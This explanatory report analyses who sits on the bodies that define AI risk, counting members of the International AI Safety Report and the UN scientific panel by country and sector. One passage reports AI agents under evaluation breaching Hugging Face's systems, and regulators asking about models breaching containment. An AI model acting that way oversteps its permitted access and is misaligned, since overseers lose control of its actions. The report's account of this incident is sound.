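# Who sits on the expert bodies that define AI risk: countries, employers and funders

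## Which bodies define AI risk, and how can their makeup be counted?

Since 2023, governments have set up several expert bodies to advise them on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The experts review research, write reports and recommend ways to test AI systems. In the European Union, they can also prompt an official inquiry into a company's model. In the process, the experts sort the dangers into categories such as cyberattacks, job losses or loss of human control over AI. Few ministries have the staff to draw up their own list, so officials often start from the experts' list.

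Some countries and kinds of employer supply more of these experts than others do. Some commentators say the membership lists prove that most of the world has no say in what counts as an AI risk. Others reply that a list of names reveals little about what ends up in a report. The debate relies on counts of a body's makeup, or how its people divide by country, sector (the kind of employer), gender, discipline and source of funding. Anyone counting works from a roster, the published list of a body's members, authors, advisers or invitees.

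### The bodies

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and on ways to manage those risks. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for the report, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of over 30 people wrote the text with full discretion over its content, and they make no policy recommendations. The report goes to governments through the AI summits, most recently in New Delhi in February 2026.

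Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They write one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs as needed, and present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, contrasts the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. Governments have no such control over what the AI panel writes, and the United Nations does not review or approve its findings.

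National AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced AI systems, have their own international network. Because its members are part of government, the network's advice reaches governments directly. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 and promised to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024). A year later they dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 the members finished their first best-practice guidance, for outside organisations that test AI models, according to the UK AISI's *International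 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, to which the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 60 people in June 2026. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. They can also send the office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. Under Article 90 of the Act, such an alert lets the Commission use its investigative powers.

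AI summits have been held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Geneva will host one in 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Each host government brings together heads of state, officials, company leaders and technologists. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) describes this mix at New Delhi. The summits produce declarations for governments to sign.

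The bodies differ in what can be counted. The Safety Report, the UN panel and the EU panel have lists of named people, the network has member institutes, and a summit has delegations and guests.

### What a risk category does

A risk category is a heading under which a body groups dangers. Bengio and colleagues use three: malicious use, including cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, including unreliable systems and loss of control; and systemic risks, including effects on the labour market and human autonomy. The UN panel divided its preliminary report of July 2026 into seven domains, including "human rights, information and democracy", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

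The Safety Report has also dropped headings. Its 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues left these out and narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities (frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at the time). They explain that the UN panel and others would cover the broader concerns. A missing heading may therefore reflect a division of labour, and it is weak evidence that they think a danger is small.

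How people classify an AI incident affects how they respond to it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the American developer, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI granted that the default reading was a lapse in basic cybersecurity. But it treated the breach mainly as a case of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Someone who sees the breach as a cybersecurity failure will ask for stronger security, whereas treating it as loss of control leads to the question of how developers train their agents, which the panel raised.

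The heading then shapes what regulators demand. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the EU experts contributed questions to formal requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about "loss-of-control incidents". The companies had to account for every instance in which a model had breached containment. In November 2026 the panel scoped its first work in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. A danger outside these areas will have to reach the agenda another way. An alert from the panel can also lead the Commission to designate a model as carrying systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report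 serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

Funding is harder to trace. Topics with a heading in an international report should do better, because an official can cite the heading when defending a research budget, but this is an inference about how budgets work. Other forces certainly affect what researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities. It found that company research concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, while attention to bias waned. Strauss and colleagues suspect that commercial incentives are the reason.

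### Ten invented experts

Suppose a panel has the ten members below. All of them are invented. Where someone has two employers, the main one comes first.

| Member | Nationality | Works in | Employer | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nigeria | United Kingdom | University | Adviser |
| B | India | United States | University, company | Writer |
| C | Brazil | Brazil | University | Adviser |
| D | China | China | University | Adviser |
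| E | Singapore | Singapore | Government | Adviser |
| F | France | United Arab Emirates | University | Adviser |
| G | United States | United States | University, company | Writer |
| H | United States | United States | Company | Adviser |
| I | United Kingdom | United Kingdom | Nonprofit | Writer |
| J | Canada | Canada | University, nonprofit | Writer |

The number of the ten who come from the Global South depends on whether they are counted by nationality or by workplace. The term (some authors prefer "Global Majority") refers loosely to the countries of Africa, Latin America and most of Asia, and for now we use it in a wide sense that includes China, Singapore and the Gulf states. A count by nationality lists each person under the country that the roster names as theirs. This gives five of ten, A to E, and the panel looks balanced. A count by workplace lists each person under the country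 where their main employer is based. This gives four, because A and B drop out and F, who is French but works in the Emirates, is added. The total changes by only one, but three people are classified differently.

Published rosters often give only nationality or only employer, which limits how members can be counted. The European Commission lists the nationality of each EU panel member, so Maksym Andriushchenko appears under Ukraine. The Safety Report lists its contributors' employers but not their nationalities, so the same researcher appears under the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, in Germany. Comparing the two bodies on the same basis requires looking up the missing information for each person.

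Quotas also don't cover the country where experts work. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the EU panel should have between one and three nationals of each member state, if there are suitable applicants, and at least four-fifths of its experts must be nationals of the EU or of three associated countries. The regulation doesn't restrict where they work. The UN allows at most two members with the same nationality or the same affiliation, a cap that may exclude world-class talent, according to a complaint published by Tech Policy Press. Ten members of ten different nationalities could still all work in the United States, as long as no more than two worked at the same university.

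Whether to count members by workplace or by nationality depends on the question. Workplace is the better guide to a person's colleagues, funders and career incentives. Nationality may be a better guide to which languages and public institutions someone knows firsthand, though it will be misleading for a person who emigrated as a young child.

The count also depends on which countries are included in the Global South. Singapore and the Gulf states are high-income economies, but they sit with the developing countries in UN negotiations. China also negotiates alongside that bloc, and its AI companies compete with the American ones. Someone who defines the Global South as the countries with little power over AI will leave all of these out. The invented panel then has three members from the Global South by nationality (A, B and C) and one by workplace (C). The share has gone from 50 per cent to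 10 with the same people on the panel, so any such count has to come with its list of countries.

Members' roles also matter, because writers decide what the text will contain, while advisers comment on it and can be overruled. Four of the ten members are writers. One of them, B, is from the Global South by nationality, and none is by workplace, wherever the line between Global North and South is drawn. The Safety Report also separates these roles. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback, and the writing team incorporates it "where appropriate". On the EU panel, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each task, so three of the 60 members may prepare an opinion. An alert, however, needs a majority of the whole panel, at least 31 votes if every seat is filled, and here each member counts equally. Advisers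 can also have real influence, since a writing team may well give more weight to a government's nominee than to its own most junior member.

People with several jobs complicate a count by sector. If only main employers count, the invented panel has one company member, H. If any company post counts, it has three. Fractional counting splits each person equally among their affiliations, so B and G add half each and the total is two. Strauss and colleagues used a fractional method for research papers: when two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half a paper. This adjustment shrank their sample by around two-fifths. They still had to give each author a single affiliation, and chose first from the institutions under study. A professor at a university outside the study who also had a post at OpenAI would therefore have counted wholly as OpenAI.

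A count by sector also depends on how the sectors are defined. The United Nations describes its 40 panel members as coming from academia, the private sector, civil society and "the technical community". Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, divides the same 40 people among academia, the private sector, civil society, government and international organisations. Bengio's entry in the Safety Report lists the Université de Montréal, the nonprofit LawZero and Mila, a research institute with close ties to the university. On a fractional count, Bengio is one-third or two-thirds academic, depending on whether Mila is classed as academic. The report lists two of its writers only as "Independent", which doesn't identify a sector. Such counts usually leave out former employers and grants.

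### From seats to concerns

A share of seats means little until one sets it against something. The representation ratio does this by dividing a group's share of the seats by its share of a chosen baseline, such as world population or published research. A ratio of 1 is exact proportion, and anything lower means under-representation. On the widest count, by nationality, the Global South has 50 per cent of the invented panel. Say, for the sake of round numbers, that it has 80 per cent of the world's people. The ratio is then

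$$\frac{0.50}{0.80} = 0.625.$$

A panel proportional to population would have eight members from the Global South, so this one, with five, falls well short. But if the baseline were published AI research, and the same countries had produced 40 per cent of it, five seats would be over-representation. Choosing a baseline therefore means judging whether seats should follow population or expertise. The definition of the Global South also affects the result, since leaving out China removes one seat from the panel count and some 1.4 billion people from the population baseline.

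All of these figures measure descriptive representation, which is whether a body has members who resemble the people affected, for example in nationality. They don't measure substantive representation, which is whether a body acts on a group's interests and concerns, whoever its members are. A body can have either kind without the other. Member A, the Nigerian at a British university, counts as a Global South member but may be a specialist in cyberattacks with no particular interest in how AI affects Nigerian workers. Member I, the Briton at a nonprofit, may have spent a decade studying those effects but doesn't count as a Global South member.

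Counts may still be useful, because people tend to notice the dangers they have lived near, and a panel without anyone from a region may never hear of a problem that is obvious there. But a roster can't show whether, or how often, this happens on AI panels. Drawing conclusions about content from a count would require, at least, evidence that experts from different countries or employers rank the dangers differently, and that the under-represented experts would have had enough power over the text to change its categories.

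## Who writes the International AI Safety Report, and who advises on it?

Bengio chairs the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which also lists 33 writers, 24 senior advisers, an Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees, 48 outside organisations that reviewed a draft, about 70 informal reviewers, and a secretariat. The report's Office of the Chair says in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) that over 100 independent experts authored the report. That count is generous, since the writing team is about a third of that size. The writing team also draws on far fewer countries than the advisory panel does.

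### The writers

Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, head the team, which also has three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Bengio and colleagues list an employer for most of them, so they can be counted by employer. The table groups writers and senior advisers by the country of their employer's head office, and panel members by the government or organisation that nominated them.

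| | Writers | Senior advisers | Advisory panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Rest of Europe | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Canada | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rest of Asia, Middle East and Pacific | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Latin America | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| EU, OECD and UN | – | – | 3 |
| Not placed | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 24 | 32 |

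Two-thirds of the writers work for American or British organisations. Five work in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and two in Canada. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, is the only writer at a Chinese institution. Nobody on the team works for an organisation in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East.

Three writers have no country in the table. Clare and Girish Sastry appear on the roster as "Independent", and Raymond Douglas is listed under Telic Research, a small group whose country is hard to determine. Several of the smaller institutes also hire remotely, so their head offices may not show where their writers live. These uncertainties could move a few people between the American, British and European rows, but they wouldn't change the overall picture much. Even if all three unplaced writers lived in the Global South, its total would rise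 from one to four.

A count by nationality would probably be more varied, since Andriushchenko, one of the three chapter leads, is unlikely to be the only writer who moved abroad to work. Making that count would require researching 33 biographies.

The table below groups the same people by sector. The panel column uses the members and job titles that the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice listed in July 2025, when two of the 33 seats were vacant and the United States still had a nominee.

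| | Writers | Senior advisers | Advisory panel, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 18 | 21 | 7 |
| Nonprofit or small research organisation | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Government | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Company | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| International organisation | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Independent | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 24 | 31 |

Fourteen of the 18 writers in the top row work at universities. The other four work at research institutes: Inria in France, the ELLIS Institute in Germany, Mila in Canada and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. The only government writer, Nicole Wheeler, works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research for the British state.

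The second row takes in organisations of rather different kinds. The Carnegie Endowment and Demos are general think tanks. Most of the others, such as Forethought, Apollo Research, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, exist largely to study advanced AI and its dangers. Someone who spends every working day on those dangers may well rank them differently from a labour economist or a privacy lawyer, and a table of countries won't pick that up. (Who funds these employers is a separate question, which comes later.)

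The report lists no writer under a company that develops frontier AI. The organisers seem careful about this separation, since the January 2025 roster notes that Pascale Fung "contributed as a Senior Adviser prior to taking up her role at Meta". Companies take part at the review stage instead.

### How the team has changed

The report has had three full writing teams since 2024, and the balance between American and British organisations, the main employers of its writers, has shifted a good deal. The interim edition of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had 17 writers, including its scientific lead. Ten worked for American organisations and one for a British organisation. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 30 writers, including the lead, with 16 at American organisations and five at British ones.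 By 2026, American and British organisations employed 11 writers each.

American and British institutions together accounted for 65 per cent of the writers in 2024, 70 per cent in 2025 and 67 per cent in 2026. This combined share changed little because the British share rose as the American share fell. The number of writers at institutions in China, including Hong Kong, fell from two to one, and no edition has had a writer based anywhere else in the Global South.

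The share of writers employed by universities also fell, from 17 of 30 in 2025 to 14 of 33 in 2026, while the number employed by nonprofits and small research organisations rose from nine to 12. Thirteen people wrote for both editions. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who led work on the 2025 text, became advisers to the chair.

Between the two editions, smaller teams wrote two short updates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (October 2025) covered new capabilities and had 18 writers. Their *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (November 2025) covered safeguards and had 13. Neither lists a writer at an institution in the Global South, including China. The range of writers seems to narrow further when the work has to be done quickly.

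### The advisers and reviewers

The chair picks the senior advisers, who are mostly well-known professors. They include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Eleven of the 24 count as American, though two of those, Vidushi Marda of the AI Collaborative and Clara Neppel of the IEEE (an engineers' association), work for organisations that have an international outlook but American head offices. Two advisers are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one is in Brazil and one is in Chile. The 2026 roster has no adviser at an African organisation, whereas the 2024 roster had Bayo Adekanmbi of Data Science Nigeria.

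Twenty-nine countries each nominated a member of the Expert Advisory Panel for 2026, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Thirteen of the 29 countries are in the Global South, broadly defined: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A narrower definition that excludes China, Singapore and the two Gulf states leaves nine.

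The Global South is far less represented on the writing team than on the panel. With its share of world population again rounded to 80 per cent, the panel's representation ratio on the wide definition is 0.56 and the writing team's is 0.04.

The panel's list of countries is the guest list that the British government drew up for the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The original rules called for a review of membership after each summit. Three more summits have taken place, and the OECD has joined, but no new country has. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are still the only African countries on the panel, and Bangladesh, Pakistan and Egypt have no representative.

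The nominees are also unrepresentative of their countries. Of the 28 national members in July 2025, 16 worked for a ministry, a public agency or a government advisory body. Japan had nominated a Sony executive, and Mexico had nominated the managing director of LobsterTel. The rest were mainly academics. Rosters can also be wrong. The July list gives the South Korean member the Nigerian member's job title, adviser to Nigeria's communications minister, whereas the January 2025 edition lists him at Seoul National University. Australia's vacant seat later went to Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

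The report now has more outside reviewers, and they are more varied. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of civil society groups that commented rose from 19 to 30, and the number of companies rose from 14 to 18. The newcomers include the African Centre for Technology Studies in Kenya, Digital Futures Lab in India, and two African technology companies, Digital Umuganda and Qhala. Some of the growth came from groups that are less independent than they look. Five of the 30 civil society reviewers (Carnegie, SaferAI, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience) each employ one of the report's writers. Another, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry.

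Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 draft. OpenAI had not reviewed the previous year's draft. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, reviewed that draft but not the 2026 one, which had no Chinese company among its reviewers. The report lists informal reviewers without their employers, so it doesn't show that James Manyika, for instance, is a senior executive at Google.

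### Who may overrule whom

The basic rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They applied to the first report, and the government meant to revise them before later ones, but the account that Bengio and colleagues give of the 2026 process fits them closely. Together they describe these steps:

1. Each participating government or organisation nominates one member of the advisory panel.
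2. The chair settles the scope and appoints the writers and senior advisers. The panel advises on content, and the secretariat advises on whom to appoint.
3. The writers draft, and outside specialists read early versions of the parts they know about.
4. The panel, the senior advisers and the company and civil society reviewers comment on a consolidated draft. The panel should meet at least twice, with the chair presiding.
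5. The secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The writing team decides which comments to act on.
6. If panel members can't agree, the chair rules on the substance. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still object may have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

Nobody in this procedure can overrule the chair. Bengio and colleagues say that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the text, but the 2024 rules gave the chair alone final authority over scope, writers and wording. The panel gave "technical feedback only". A government that dislikes a paragraph, such as Kenya's or Indonesia's, can have its nominee object and have the objection printed, but Bengio, as chair, can still keep the paragraph.

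The rules give a lot of authority to one person, the chair, Yoshua Bengio. He also co-chairs the UN panel, Xinhua reported, and has strong public views on AI policy. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview at the 2026 launch, he argued that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest, but said he was speaking as a researcher, not as chair.

The panel's advice still has some effect. In the foreword to the interim edition, Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" before it commented on the full draft. At least one member has also used the right to dissent. In the same edition, Ireland's representative recorded a concern that the report's general tone was too negative. The two full editions since then have no separate section for differing views, which could mean that the panel was content, that the writers had accommodated the objections,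 or that nobody thought a dissent was worth the trouble. Outsiders have little evidence to tell which, because the secretariat doesn't have to publish the panel's comments or the writers' replies.

The secretariat has no formal say over the text, but it helps to recruit writers, arrange the panel, gather the panel's comments and advise the chair on making the text useful to officials. Nine of its 14 named staff in 2026 worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, and five at Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio is scientific adviser. Britain also commissioned the report and holds the copyright. The British government has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a permanent international home, according to its *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

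In the same place, the UK government states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This can't be literally true, because government nominees and companies commented on the draft and the writers acted on some of their comments. The claim is more plausible if it means that no government or company could insist on a change. Neither the rules nor the roster can show whether the staff of a British agency, who work daily with the chair, tilt the report towards British priorities.

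### The missing American nominee

The United States had a seat on the panel from the start. Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce held it for the interim and first full editions, and Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department, was on the July 2025 list. Both key updates, in October and November 2025, still gave the number of countries as 30. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out on 3 February 2026 and gave the number as 29. Only the United States had left, and its departure therefore became visible between November and early February.

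When the report was published, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. He said that American officials had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one, and that wider agreement between countries would have been better. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision, and no American official seems to have explained it publicly.

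The reason may have been the text or a wider retreat from international bodies, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The administration had also shown impatience with the subject. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). But hostility to safety talk can't be the whole explanation, because the Commerce Department kept its nominee on the panel for months after that speech.

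The withdrawal of the United States, home to the largest AI companies, shows that a seat on the panel decides little. The report still appeared on time, with 11 writers from American organisations and with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its reviewers. It lost an official channel to the US government and some of its claim to speak for an international consensus. American institutions have fewer writers than in 2025, but the chair appoints the writers, and nothing on record connects the fall with the government's withdrawal.

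### Independence, speed and breadth

Bengio defends the design mainly on the grounds of independence. In his 2024 and 2025 forewords, he wrote that it mattered to him that the British government had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists writing the report. If 29 governments had to approve the wording, those with AI industries to protect could soften inconvenient findings.

Speed comes next. The interim edition took six months. By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose governments approve each summary line by line, typically needs five to seven years for a cycle, according to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*. (The UK government said in 2024 that the climate panel's practice had inspired its own principles, but it did not copy this part.)

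The lighter procedure allowed a late addition to the first full edition. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then published test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any in the draft, and Bengio added a chair's note about them before publication in January. Reopening the text would have been much harder if governments had already approved it line by line. Even so, a yearly report proved too slow. In the first key update, Bengio and colleagues explained that significant changes now happen within months and sometimes weeks.

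Pouget and colleagues accept much of this but make three criticisms in a paper that came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford institute. They object that only a few dozen countries took part, most of them high-income, that the British government set the procedures unilaterally, and that the chair had full editorial control. The first criticism still holds, since 18 of the 29 countries on the 2026 panel are high-income economies. The UK government disputes the second, saying that the chair and the panel agreed the procedures. The panel and the procedures became public on the same day in February 2024, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much the members could have changed.

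Two of the paper's co-authors, Ng and Scott Singer, are on the report's 2026 writing team, and the paper describes the report's faults as inevitable compromises in a new and urgent project. It proposes that the United Nations produce a slower report that governments help to write, while independent scientists continue to produce a quick annual one about advanced AI, with "greater global inclusion" than the British-led version. It argues that scientific rigour alone doesn't persuade governments, and that they are more likely to act on findings they helped produce. A country that cares more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it may ignore a report that barely covers its concerns.

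Independence and speed are good reasons to deny governments a veto and to limit the panel, the broadest of the layers, to giving advice. They don't explain the makeup of the writing team, which the chair is free to choose. Bengio could appoint a researcher in São Paulo, Nairobi or Bangalore without giving any government a say or delaying the report. The 2024 rules even ask for writers "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise".

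The remaining explanation is expertise. The people who know most about frontier AI may be concentrated at American and British institutions, in which case a team picked on merit would look much like this one. This surely explains part of the team's makeup. But the 2026 edition also covers labour markets, scams, manipulation and human autonomy, and useful knowledge of these subjects is more widespread than the skill of testing a frontier model. Even if institutions in the Global South accounted for only a tenth of the relevant expertise, a proportional team of 33 would include about three of their researchers, whereas this one has only Ng.

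## Where do the members of the UN's scientific panel come from?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a far more international membership than the International AI Safety Report's writing team. By nationality, the panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, and half of them are from the Global South. But many work outside their home countries. Only two members are American, yet at least seven work in the United States. Eight members are African by nationality, but only three or four work in Africa.

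### Who should choose the experts

Governments spent much of 2025 arguing over how to pick the panel. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, wanted something close to the climate panel. In February the G77 proposed a plenary of government representatives, a steering bureau that member states would elect with fair representation for each region, and working groups of independent experts nominated through a process similar to the climate panel's. A month later it said that governments should have a defined role because the panel needed political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility.

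Tony Oweke, who represented the developing countries' bloc in AI negotiations and later wrote about the panel for the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls that these countries wanted more involvement in nominating experts and a light form of government guidance. He says the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke was a party to the dispute, but the European Union's account is consistent with his. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the EU's speaker said the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the UN's summary of the meeting.

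Governments that choose the experts can choose ones who won't embarrass them. But a poor country with few famous AI researchers may need a formal right to nominate members if it is to get anyone onto the panel.

Costa Rica and Spain, which ran the talks, tried several compromises. In March they suggested that the Secretary-General appoint 20 experts to direct the work and that the Assembly elect a 40-member advisory committee, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, they proposed in May that a separate committee appoint a single panel of 40, with half the committee coming from government nominations and half from the Secretary-General. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) offered another compromise,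 in which the Secretary-General would draw up a list of experts with no direct ties to government or industry and a council of 40 states would approve it.

The UN General Assembly's June draft dropped the appointment committee. The Secretary-General would recommend a closed list, giving "due consideration" to nominations from governments and others. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the digital rights group GPD, argued that this gave states too much power over the selection, and reported that the G77 and China would not support the draft either. A later draft that month added a limit of two members per nationality. By 17 July the text had lost both this limit and the mention of government nominations, and instead allowed no more than two members from the same institution.

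The final resolution, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025, restored both, kept the limit on affiliations and barred UN employees from serving. The G77 joined the consensus but repeated that meaningful participation in nominations was important to it. Richer countries had largely got what they wanted on control, while developing countries had more success on the panel's makeup. The resolution requires geographical balance, a co-chair from a developing country, and attention to candidates from countries at different levels of technological development.

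A stronger government role would probably have brought in more people who work in the countries they were listed under, and more civil servants like those on the Safety Report's advisory panel.

### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

Applications were open from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Under the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, the post was unpaid and applications had to be in English, which favours people with a secure salary and an international career. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries still applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*, and about one in 65 got a seat.

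Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* names the three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, then sent the Assembly a list of 40 names. His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told reporters that the candidates were chosen for their expertise in AI, with geography and gender also considered, according to Lennon's *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*.

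On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the UN's summary, the American delegate, who had asked for the vote, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that she also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained of "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel.

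Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov. Russia had nominated him, and he is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned Russian bank. The UN's summary gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

The complaint about transparency has some merit. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but its account doesn't break the applicants down by country or explain why these 40 were chosen over the rest. Outsiders can't tell whether few researchers working in Africa applied or many applied and were rejected.

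Another 72 of the 193 member states recorded no vote. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an essay by a former staff member of the UN's nuclear agency, notes that small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent and suggests that absence often signals quiet dissatisfaction. It can also have practical causes, since small missions may not be able to staff every meeting and a country two years behind on its UN dues loses its vote. The G77 (2026), speaking that day for most of the developing world, welcomed the list and recognised the effort to draw members from different regions.

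### Counting the panel by nationality and by workplace

The UN's *Panel Members* page lists one country for each person. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. The limit of two per nationality would have allowed a panel drawn from only 20 countries, but Guterres spread the seats across 37.

The page also has a short biography of each member, which usually gives an employer. Eleven people clearly work outside the country that the UN lists for them:

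| Member | Listed country | Works in | Main employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Kenya | Microsoft |
| Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | Luxembourg | University of Luxembourg |
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | United States | Princeton University |
| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | Switzerland | ETH Zurich |
| Rita Orji | Nigeria | Canada | Dalhousie University |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | United States | Carnegie Mellon University |
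| Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | United States | Washington University in St. Louis |
| Aleksandra Korolova | Latvia | United States | Princeton University |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | United States | Salesforce |
| Anna Korhonen | Finland | United Kingdom | University of Cambridge |
| Mark Coeckelbergh | Belgium | Austria | University of Vienna |

Another seven are hard to assign to a country. Johanna Pirker has posts in Munich and Graz, and Bernhard Schölkopf has ties to institutes in Germany and Switzerland, but both work in Europe. The entries for the other five don't make even the region clear. Maria Ressa co-founded Rappler, a Philippine news site, and is a professor at Columbia University in New York. The entries for Awa Bousso Dramé (Cabo Verde), Bilal Mateen (Pakistan) and Maximilian Nickel (Germany) list employers but no location, and the entry for Carlos Coello Coello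 (Mexico) lists no employer.

| Region | By nationality | By workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Asia, Middle East and Pacific | 12 | 9 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 2 |
| Europe, including Russia and Türkiye | 13 | 12 |
| United States and Canada | 3 | 9 |
| Not placed | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

These figures broadly agree with an earlier count by Kherroubi Garcia (2026) in *Tech Futures*, which found nine members working in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and three in Africa. The biographies alone support only seven in the United States and two in the United Kingdom. Kherroubi Garcia seems to have reached the higher totals by placing Ressa and Nickel in the United States, and Dramé and Mateen in the United Kingdom. Ressa's placement is the most debatable. Moving her to the Philippines would cut the American total to eight, and Africa would have four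 if Dramé turned out to work in Cabo Verde, but neither correction would change the pattern.

Regional totals also depend on which countries the counter includes in each region. Desmarais, in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, counted 12 seats for Europe, including Türkiye and Russia but leaving out Britain.

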